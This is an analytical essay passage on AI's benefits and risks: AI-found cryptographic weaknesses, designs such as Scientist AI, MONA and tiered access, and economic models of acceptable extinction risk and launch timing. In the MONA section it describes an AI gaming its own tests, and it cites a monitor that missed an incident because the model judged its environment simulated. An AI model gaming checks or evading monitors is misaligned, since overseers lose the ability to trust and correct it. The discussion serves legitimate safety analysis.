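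The people at risk are those who still rely on old equipment with 1,024-bit keys, which the industry has been retiring for years. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that a single forgery takes about four billion requests, so even they have some protection. Antipov also reports a 3.5-fold saving in computing. This makes no practical difference to the security of a 2,048-bit key, which by standard estimates takes billions of times more work to break than a 1,024-bit one.

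People also develop such attacks without AI. In September, researchers made a different forgery practical against 1,024-bit keys. It also lowers the estimated security of larger keys in some uses, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*. The same month, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle computers to factor an 896-bit number. This was a record, but 2,048-bit numbers remained far out of reach, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

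Timing can decide whether a discovery like this does good or harm. HAWK was a candidate for a new signature standard that would resist quantum computers, and experts had studied it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in it in July 2026. The model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), the discovery cut the work of recovering a secret key in the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of nearly 70 million, and the designers withdrew the scheme. No system in use depended on HAWK, so the discovery did almost no harm and kept a flawed scheme from being adopted. If the same model had found the same flaw ten years after banks adopted the scheme, the result could have been disastrous.

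The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because so many new schemes are still under review. His argument depends on AI not undermining all of cryptography's hard problems at once. In late November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack that it says lowers long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new standards. The attack has no practical effect on today's systems.

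On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also report that the National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. A new encryption standard can't protect data they have already copied. Still, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

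### Systems that do one thing

One way to keep the benefit without the danger is to build systems that can do only one kind of work. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Its public database covers more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold can't plan a break-in, and neither could AlphaGo, which was inventive but could only place stones on a Go board. This suggests that creativity becomes dangerous mainly when a system can take a wide range of actions.

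People who rely on narrow AI give up breadth. AlphaFold doesn't choose which protein to study, work out why an experiment failed, or borrow an idea from another field. It also learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had determined over decades, and few fields have data like that. The famous proofs of autumn 2026 came from general models.

A narrow system can still be dangerous within its field. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, changed the scoring of a drug-design system so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. That change was enough to turn a search for medicines into a search for poisons. In under six hours, the system generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. Nobody made the molecules, and making them would be much harder than designing them.

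### A scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio would keep the breadth but remove the agency, the ability to plan and act toward goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about them, giving each answer a probability. It would have no goals in the world, and so no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

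Such a system couldn't run a laboratory or spend a week pursuing its own leads, so people would have to do more of the work, and research would be slower. It is harder to judge how much it would lose in mathematics, because looking for a proof involves choosing what to try next, which is already a kind of planning. Its designers would have to allow planning about lemmas while preventing planning about anything else.

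Some risk would remain even if the design worked. A user could ask which action would most likely achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again, and the user and the system together would be an agent. Correct instructions for breaking a cipher are also just as dangerous when they come from a system with no goals. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. That may be its most practical use, though it wouldn't remove the danger of building those agents.

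### Approval for every step

DeepMind's *MONA* (2025) keeps the agent but changes how it is rewarded. Ordinary training credits an action for its later results, so if a strange first step leads to a high score ten steps later, the system learns to take that step. Under MONA, the reward for a step excludes later results. It is the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects.

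Suppose an AI programmer writes the tests in one step and the program in the next. Ordinary training may teach it to write easy tests so that its program passes. MONA instead rewards it for writing tests that the overseer considers good, so it has no reason to learn a plan that the overseer can't follow, even if the plan would work.

Unfortunately, move 37 looked like that sort of plan. An overseer who shared the commentators' first reaction would have given it a low score, and a system trained on such scores would have learned to avoid it. A better overseer, with more time or help from another program, might have seen why the move was good. But the system's strategy still can't go far beyond what its overseers can recognise as promising. This is a serious restriction, because people want the system to find what they would miss.

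How serious it is depends on what counts as a step. If a whole proof is one step, the system can be as inventive as it likes within the proof, and Lean can check the result. The paper accepts that the system can also cheat within a step, but describes this as easier to fix than cheating across many steps. The system may also learn to win approval it doesn't deserve. One of Anthropic's monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

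### One model, two sets of safeguards

Tiered access leaves the model's abilities in place and restricts who can use them. Anthropic uses it for Fable and Mythos, the two versions of one model. With the 5.2 release of November 2026, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos and everyone else gets Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

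A novelist or a topologist loses almost nothing under this arrangement, but it hurts people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as a security student or a biologist in a small laboratory that doesn't get approval. The remaining risks include users who find a way around the safeguards, dishonest staff at approved organisations, and thieves who copy the model.

Safeguards against misuse can also stop a model that misbehaves on its own. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The filters were off because nobody can measure how well a model hacks while a filter is blocking it. So developers have to go without this protection in some of the tests they use to measure how dangerous a model is.

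### How far the package comes apart

Theorems are probably the easiest benefit to separate from the danger. A system that looks for proofs needs computers, a library of mathematics and Lean, but not the internet, a bank account or millions of customers. If developers isolated such a system and released only the proofs that Lean had checked, people would get most of the mathematical benefit and avoid most of the ways the system could do harm.

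Isolation can fail, as it did in Anthropic's tests because of a simple setup error, and an isolated general model keeps all its other abilities. Someone would also have to decide what to do with a theorem that weakens a cipher. It would be hard to stop the system from finding such theorems without giving up a good part of number theory.

In medicine, the benefit is harder to separate from the danger, at least if progress is to be as fast as Dario Amodei hopes. Narrow systems can predict protein structures and design molecules, and they have brought one drug to its final trial. But Amodei's forecast relies on millions of AI systems that design experiments, direct the work and follow up on surprises. Requiring a person to approve every step would slow them down enormously, and a Scientist AI could only advise. The hope is to train agents that persist with a problem but stop at the right point,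 as Opus 5.5 did with the faulty tests.

That hope is reasonable, since newer models do behave better. But nobody yet knows how to show in advance that an agent will stop when it should, and the benefits that could save the most lives depend most on solving this problem.

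## How large a risk of extinction could the gains justify?

In economic models, the largest extinction risk that the gains could justify ranges from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than one in three. The range comes mostly from different assumptions about how much people gain from being richer and how much they value staying alive, rather than from disagreement about AI.

The best-known models are by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, whose paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) presents two. In one, people decide how long to run a dangerous AI system before switching it off. In the other, they decide once and for all whether to build it. Both models require a way to compare wealth with survival.

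### What a year of life is worth

Economists compare the gains with the risk of extinction using utility, a number for how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption (the goods and services a person uses). Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Utility rises with consumption, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before because people buy what they need most first.

The curvature of utility, written γ, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person's consumption rises. When consumption doubles, that value falls to a half of what it was if γ = 1, a quarter if γ = 2, and an eighth if γ = 3. A higher γ also means more aversion to risk, because a person who would benefit little from extra wealth is less willing to risk what they have to get it.

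When γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and utility approaches a ceiling.

Jones uses the value of a statistical life to put a price on survival. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, which is a typical figure for the United States. This figure reflects what people pay to avoid small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for their lives.

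Jones spreads the $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c), where u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) gives the value of the year in dollars, and dividing that by c gives its value in years of consumption.

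If today's consumption counts as 1 and v is 6 today, log utility is u = 6 + ln c, and utility with γ = 2 is u = 7 − 1/c. Both give 6 today. Log utility has no upper limit, but with γ = 2 utility never exceeds 7, however much consumption grows.

### When to switch it off

In Jones's simpler model, people run the AI for T years, then switch it off and live forever at the level of consumption reached by then. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and the AI has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

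To find the best T, compare the cost and the benefit of one more year. The cost is a chance δ of losing everything, or δ × u(c). The benefit is extra consumption of g × c, each unit of which is worth u′(c). People should keep going while the benefit is larger and stop when the two are equal:

δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), which is the same as v(c) = g/δ.

So the AI should run until v, the value of a year of life, reaches g/δ years of consumption. As people get richer, v rises, because they have better lives to lose and gain less from another dollar.

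Jones tries g = 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and an annual extinction risk of δ = 1%, so g/δ is 10. Since v is only 6 today, it makes sense to start using the AI. In the first year, the extinction risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6%, of a year's consumption, while growth adds 10%.

With log utility, v is 6 + ln c, so it reaches 10 when ln c = 4 and people are about 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67%. A planner with log utility would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people about 55 times as rich. By comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

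With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer. The planner would switch the AI off after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. With γ = 3, the planner would switch it off after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%.

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v. In the first year, the expected loss would be worth 12% of a year's consumption and the gain only 10%, so the planner should never switch the AI on. This is true for any γ, because γ affects when to stop but not whether to start. With 10% growth, starting makes sense only if the yearly risk is no higher than 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

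Jones says that the 1% and 2% yearly risks are "completely made up". This makes the log result hard to use, because doubling the risk changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Someone who isn't very risk-averse needs to know the yearly risk quite precisely to choose a policy, and nobody knows it that precisely.

The model also overstates the case for AI because it assumes the economy stops growing once the AI is off. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* allows 2% growth without AI. This shortens the optimal time to run the AI, in one case from 37 years to 15, and in some cases the planner never turns it on.

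### A single gamble

Jones's other model fits the decision about superintelligence better. In it, people decide once whether to build the AI. If they build it, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%. If they don't, growth stays at 2%. Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year, counting later years for less. Let U₀ be the total without AI and U₁ the total if people build the AI and survive. The two choices have equal expected utility when (1 − δ) × U₁ = U₀, so the highest acceptable risk is δ = 1 − U₀/U₁.

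When γ = 2, utility in each year is 7 − 1/c, a ceiling of 7 minus a shortfall that shrinks as people get richer. Jones counts each year for 2% less than the year before, with 1 percentage point of that for mortality. A steady 7 a year then adds up to 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, growth is 2%, so the shortfall shrinks by 2% a year on top of the 2% discount and adds up to 1/0.04, or 25. With AI, growth is 10%, and the shortfall adds up to 1/0.12, or about 8. The future is therefore worth 325 without AI and about 342 with it, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%.

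If AI made everyone infinitely rich on the first day, the shortfall would disappear and the future would be worth 350, but the cutoff would rise only to 7.1%. Wealth can do no more than remove the shortfall, which was 25 of the 350. The rest comes from people being alive at something like today's standard of living, and extinction would destroy all of it. As Jones told SIEPR, 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity".

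The ceiling on the value of a year does not limit the gains from longer life. Suppose AI also halves mortality from 1% a year to 0.5%, which in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The yearly discount then falls from 2% to 1.5%. If every year reached the ceiling of 7, the future would be worth 7/0.015, or 467. The model values it at 458, which raises the cutoff to 29%. Luxuries can raise the value of a year from 6 to at most 7, whereas an additional year of life adds at least 6.

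| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any extinction risk below 100%. Jones finds this unappealing, and it's a good reason to doubt that log utility (γ = 1) describes what people want.

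For anyone with γ = 2 or more, the case for taking a large risk rests almost entirely on medical gains. In the same model, halving mortality with no extra growth gives a cutoff of about 26%. The case therefore depends heavily on whether AI would bring those gains. If medicine without AI would achieve half of that reduction, bringing mortality to 0.75%, the cutoff falls from 29% to about 18%. Part of that progress might come from narrow systems that carry far less risk.

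The growth assumption is also generous, as Jones admits. Even raising growth from 2% to 3% would be a historic achievement. If AI did that but did not improve health, the cutoff with γ = 2 would be 1.5%.

### How much is wealth worth?

Nobody has measured γ for a choice like this one. Economists estimate it from ordinary decisions about work, saving and insurance, and most estimates are above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) treats 1.5 as realistic. With that value, Jones's single gamble has a cutoff of about 10%, or 34% if AI also halves mortality. But ordinary decisions involve changes like a pay rise or a lost job, so they are weak evidence of how people would feel about being 55 times as rich.

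One could object that assuming a ceiling on utility undervalues invention. In his slides for a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones argues that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television and would rather have more years to enjoy what they own. But growth also brings new kinds of goods. In 1870, no amount of money could buy a telephone call or a course of antibiotics, and AI might invent things that matter as much.

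The objection has some force, but inventions that don't lengthen lives would have to be extraordinary to justify a large risk. To justify a 20% risk, the average future year would have to be worth about 8.1, compared with 6 today and a ceiling of 7. Someone who believes new science and art could make life a third better than it is now can reasonably reject the ceiling, but most people who have lived through the past 40 years of growth would probably find such an improvement hard to believe.

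### Everyone at once

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. A selfish individual faces a one-in-ten chance of dying in either case. Jones notes that many people see the two very differently, which could lead to lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

I think most people are right to see them differently, at least if they care about anything beyond their own survival. Humanity could recover after losing a tenth of its people. Jones's model leaves out this recovery because it sets births proportional to the population, so a tenth fewer people now means a tenth fewer in every later generation. Extinction also ends every project people hoped others would carry on, including mathematics.

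Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument for the same conclusion. A lineage can survive if its members run separate risks, because some of them will live and have children, but not if a single risk kills them all. Evolution should therefore favour more caution about shared risks than about equal individual ones, and the risks people take in their own lives are a poor guide to the risks humanity should take.

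This assumption matters most for the high cutoffs. The 29% comes from weighing deaths that medicine would prevent one by one against a chance that everyone dies together. If extinction is k times as bad as Jones assumes, every cutoff in the single gamble is divided by k. If k is 10, the 29% becomes 2.9% and the 4.9% becomes about 0.5%.

### Caring more about the future

If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the yearly discount, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and with no discounting it falls to zero. Extinction would destroy an endless future, and wealth can improve that future only up to the ceiling.

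If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Longer lives benefit every later generation, so giving the future more weight also increases the value placed on them.

The 91% comes mostly from the difference between two discount rates. In this version, each year counts for 0.55% less than the one before if there is no AI, and 0.05% less if there is. A steady stream of utility adds up to eleven times as much at the lower rate, so the break-even risk is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. Part of the gain is a larger population, because mortality falls while the birth rate stays the same. As a check, Jones offers a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year but live twice as long. A planner who doesn't discount would then accept a risk of up to 50%. That is more believable than 91%, but it still depends on treating extinction as no worse than the sum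 of individual deaths.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), extends the population effect. An AI that could double lifespans could presumably change birth rates as well. If it raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff would rise from 30% to 52%, and with still faster growth the planner would accept almost certain extinction for a small chance of a vast population. To avoid this, harsimony made each additional person add less value than the one before. The cutoff then falls to 36% if value grows with the log of population, and to 8% if the added value diminishes faster. Different views on population ethics can therefore change the cutoff more than sixfold, even under the same assumptions about AI.

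### A much lower cutoff

Growiec and Prettner reach a far stricter answer than Jones, even though they assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year, three times his rate. With γ = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, their cutoff for an immediate risk of extinction is 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, a slip for the 0.0028 in their table.) The cutoff falls to about 0.001%, or one in 87,000, with γ = 2 and rises to 45% with log utility.

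Growiec and Prettner attribute the low figures to risk aversion, but the value they give to life explains more. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, which would make a statistical life worth roughly $700 million. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption and their other assumptions stayed the same, the cutoff would be about 16% instead of 0.28%.

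A cutoff of 0.28% may still be right. Someone who thinks extinction is more than 50 times as bad as the individual deaths added together would lower the cutoff from 16% to 0.28%. But that is a moral claim, and estimates of how people handle their money can't support it.

Growiec and Prettner improve on Jones by asking what happens if the danger comes later. An AI might behave well at first and then fail to correct its goals as the world changes. With the same γ, discounting and growth, their planner would accept a 1.2% chance of extinction after 50 years, on top of a 0.003% chance at the start. If the risk keeps rising as people get richer, the planner should not build the AI at all.

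At a 3% discount rate, the planner would also accept certain extinction, provided it came at least 196 years later. Everything after year 196 carries only 0.28% of the total weight, so losing all of it is as bad as a 0.28% risk of losing everything today. I take this as an argument against using a 3% rate for extinction, even though it works well for choosing between bridges, because it gives almost no weight to the people who would be alive in 2222.

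In their model, growth of 30% a year also requires AI to take over the important decisions, because people would be too slow. If they are right, people can't have the fastest growth and still be able to overrule the AI. It would then be even harder to get the gain without the risk than it is in mathematics or medicine.

### Is refraining safe, and would the AI kill us?

Jones's planner can avoid all risk by refusing to build AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". If dangerous technologies already exist, further progress can reduce the total risk by producing protective technology sooner or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety.

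This is a fair criticism. Suppose that without AI there is a 1% chance of extinction, perhaps from an engineered pandemic, and that AI would prevent it. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 5.8%, so this background risk justifies a roughly equal amount of additional AI risk. It can't justify a 10% AI risk unless the world without AI is itself very dangerous. Growiec and Prettner believe that the background risk is far smaller than the risk from AI. They add that AI could also increase the background risk, for example by designing pathogens.

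Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that these models assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Thompson compares it to a strong ruler. A ruler who faces rivals can't take too much, because people would leave. One who has no rivals but plans to stay still wants productive subjects, since ruined subjects pay nothing later. Even a bandit passing through can't steal what people haven't made yet, so he may benefit from trading with them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that cares little about the future and that people can neither punish nor escape.

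Thompson's argument would lower the estimate of δ without changing the cutoff. It depends on people producing something useful to the AI that it can't get more easily without them. Serfs were useful to their lords because nothing else could work the fields. An AI that does every job better than people, and needs the same land and energy, might have little reason to keep them alive. The argument is more reassuring about the period before AI reaches that point.

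### What to spend on making it safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will come whatever anyone decides and works out how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US income per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to more than 5% of income a year.

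Willingness to pay to reduce the risk justifies spending only if the spending is effective. In Jones's model, people can spend part of their income for ten years to reduce a one-time risk at the end of that period. The baseline risk is 1%. Spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. People in the model value only their own lives, not those of later generations.

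The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Among eight billion people, that reduction would prevent about 27 million expected deaths. When Jones changed one assumption at a time, the best share of GDP fell to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, and rose to 29.5% if people also valued one future generation as large as the present one.

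To test more combinations, Jones ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn inputs, including a baseline risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was best to spend at least 1%, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. When Jones let the baseline risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

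These percentages describe the ranges that Jones chose, not real-world odds, and nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. The case for spending more is still strong, because it doesn't require much precision. Jones's range for the risk is low compared with expert opinion. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A comparison with Covid-19 also supports spending more, since Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

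Actual spending is far below these levels. A newspaper column in DT Next put it at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. Jones now argues that $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP, would be easy to justify. Even someone who rejects most of the model could accept that figure.

Growiec and Prettner go much further. Even with log utility, the least cautious case they consider here, their planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Their AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, so people who gave up that much would be back at their old standard of living in about seven years. The 87.5% figure therefore reflects how rich they expect people to become more than what anyone could spend today.

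A newer model, in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), focuses on the unknown effect of safety research. In it, a developer divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger models. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of permanently losing control of AI at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. Gan's developer instead works only on safety at first. It then follows the original development path with the larger supply of computing power it has by that time, and uses what is left over for more safety research. Under fairly pessimistic assumptions about how well that research works, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

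Gan reports the risk and the cost separately and doesn't say whether 8% is acceptable. If losing control is as bad as extinction, then by Jones's cutoffs for γ = 2, a risk of 8% is too high to accept for wealth alone, even infinite wealth, but low enough to accept if AI would halve mortality. A risk of 75% is far too high in both cases.

The drop from 75% to 8% comes entirely from doing safety research before building the strongest models. Jones's single gamble leaves out this option because it compares building the AI now with never building it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model and Houlden's extension both add the option of waiting. If waiting can reduce the risk that much, a cutoff of 29% does not justify accepting a 29% risk today, because people might get the same longer lives a few years later at a much lower risk.

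## Is it better to build it now, later or never?

If only people alive today count, the best time to launch superintelligence may be within a few years, even though most of them would find the risk appalling. If future generations count too, it could be worth waiting decades to make the launch safer. Never launching is best only if the risk starts high and no amount of work reduces it.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

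*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease might die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

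The comparison with surgery also applies to timing. A patient can wait for a better surgeon but may die of the disease first. Similarly, researchers could use a delay to make superintelligence safer, but people would keep dying of conditions it might have cured.

A failed launch differs from a failed operation because it might leave no survivors, while the rest of the world outlives a patient who dies in surgery. This difference matters less in Bostrom's paper than it might elsewhere, because he deliberately takes a person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for future work.

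### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom's first model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

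(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or one in three. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the cutoff would return to two in three.

The 97% figure is the break-even point of Bostrom's simplest model, not a risk he calls acceptable, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He notes that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. Most people would call it a massacre to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, but it would count as an improvement under the model because average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42.

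The 1,400 years are also an untested assumption about medicine, but doubting it makes surprisingly little difference in this model because the number is so large. Suppose a successful launch has only a 1% chance of bringing such long lives and a 99% chance of adding nothing. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then about 54 years, and the cutoff is still 25%. A model that justifies a one-in-four chance of killing everyone for a 1% chance of very long lives gives too much weight to the distant future.

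Discounting the future at 3% a year lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44%. At that rate, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today, so a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 present years and an ordinary 40-year one about 18. If there is only a 1% chance of the long lives, the cutoff falls below 1%. So anyone who discounts the future at an ordinary rate needs to be fairly confident about radical life extension before taking a large risk for it.

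### How long to wait

The first model leaves out the most important option, launching later. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is 18% after one year and about 16% after two. Meanwhile, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year.

The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would cost as many lives as it saves. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, one more year removes 2 percentage points of risk. In the same year 2.5% of people die, and 80% of those would have survived a launch, so the wait also costs 2 points. The exact solution is to launch once the risk reaches

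(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate of safety progress (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). With Bostrom's numbers, that is 18.6%.

The table gives some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
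|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk favour an early launch. If the initial risk is 50% and progress cuts it by only 1% a year, waiting another year removes half a percentage point of risk, but the deaths in that year are equivalent to 1.25 points, so waiting isn't worth it. If progress cuts the risk by 90% a year, waiting is very worthwhile, but nearly all the risk is gone in under two years. The longest waits come at rates in between, when each year still helps enough to justify waiting and the work takes many years.

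In Bostrom's models, people launch early when progress is either very slow or very fast, but they take a much higher risk when it is slow. With progress of 1% a year, they launch immediately, at a 50% risk of killing everyone. With progress of 90% a year, they launch when that risk is about 1%. Most of the waits are modest, as Bostrom says, but with progress of 10% a year, people launch after a modest wait with the risk still at nearly one in five.

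### Too many deaths in the first year

The constant death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. A rate of 2.5% among eight billion people means 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The model uses the right average remaining life but spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people alive today will die several decades from now.

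This doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, but it matters a lot for a short delay, because the harm of a delay is the number of people who die during it. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, then with realistic death rates and the ageing of today's population taken into account, the best wait is about ten years instead of eight months. The risk at launch falls from nearly 19% to about 7%. So even on a purely person-affecting view, the launch date from Bostrom's simplest timing model is too early.

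### Discounting, better lives and enough years

Bostrom also tests how much other assumptions change the result. With a 3% discount rate, centuries of extra life lose most of their value, so it is worth waiting longer. If the initial risk is 50% and progress is 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If progress is only 1% a year, it rises from zero to 29 years. In the most extreme case he considers, with a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 825 years, which means never for people alive today.

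Better lives after a successful launch, by contrast, shorten the wait. If life would be twice as good as it is now, the 11.3-year wait falls to 6.7 years with the same discounting. Making it 10,000 times as good would not shorten the wait much further. Once the benefit is large enough, the chance of living to receive it is what matters, and people can lose that chance by dying either during the wait or in the launch.

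Most people probably don't value their thousandth year as much as their next one. Few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, although they would break even in expected years. Bostrom accounts for this with a curve, based on health economics research, on which doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.67 times as good. With discounting and better lives also included, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4.

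After all three changes, the risk at launch is still about 21%. The curve is fairly gentle, and Bostrom took it from research on ordinary health choices, which is weak evidence of how anyone feels about living for 1,400 years. Someone who thinks 200 good years would be nearly as good as 1,400 has much less reason to take that risk.

### A pause at the end

In these models, a year of safety work is equally productive whenever it happens. But Bostrom thinks it will be most productive just after the system is built and before its general release, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk first falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then at 25% for a year and 5% for five years. After that it falls by 2% a year.

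If such a system existed today, the best pause before launch would be 1.3 years, whether the risk started at 20% or 50%. In that time, a 20% risk would fall to about 10.5%, and a 50% risk to about 26%. Waiting longer would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay, because the easiest safety work would already be done.

Bostrom's advice, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it. Suppose the system is ten years away, the initial risk is 20%, and safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime. If development isn't sped up, the best plan is to pause for three and a half months once the system exists, and launch at a risk of about 8%. If developers could build the system immediately, the best plan would be to build it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%. Building it immediately adds about two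 percentage points of risk and brings the launch forward by nine years.

This assumes that hurrying doesn't make the system itself more dangerous, which is hard to believe when developers are racing each other. The advice also depends on developers stopping once they have built the system, before they release it. A company that had raced for years to build the most valuable product in history would have to leave it unreleased for more than a year, with competitors close behind.

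Bostrom acknowledges that pauses can go wrong. One that comes too early may exhaust the public's patience, and a national one may push the work into the military or abroad. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, progress may be dangerously sudden when it ends. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban. He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any lead today is only a few months, shorter than the 1.3 years his scenario calls for. A 1.3-year pause would require rivals or governments to cooperate, and he considers government-imposed pauses riskier.

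### What safety tests change

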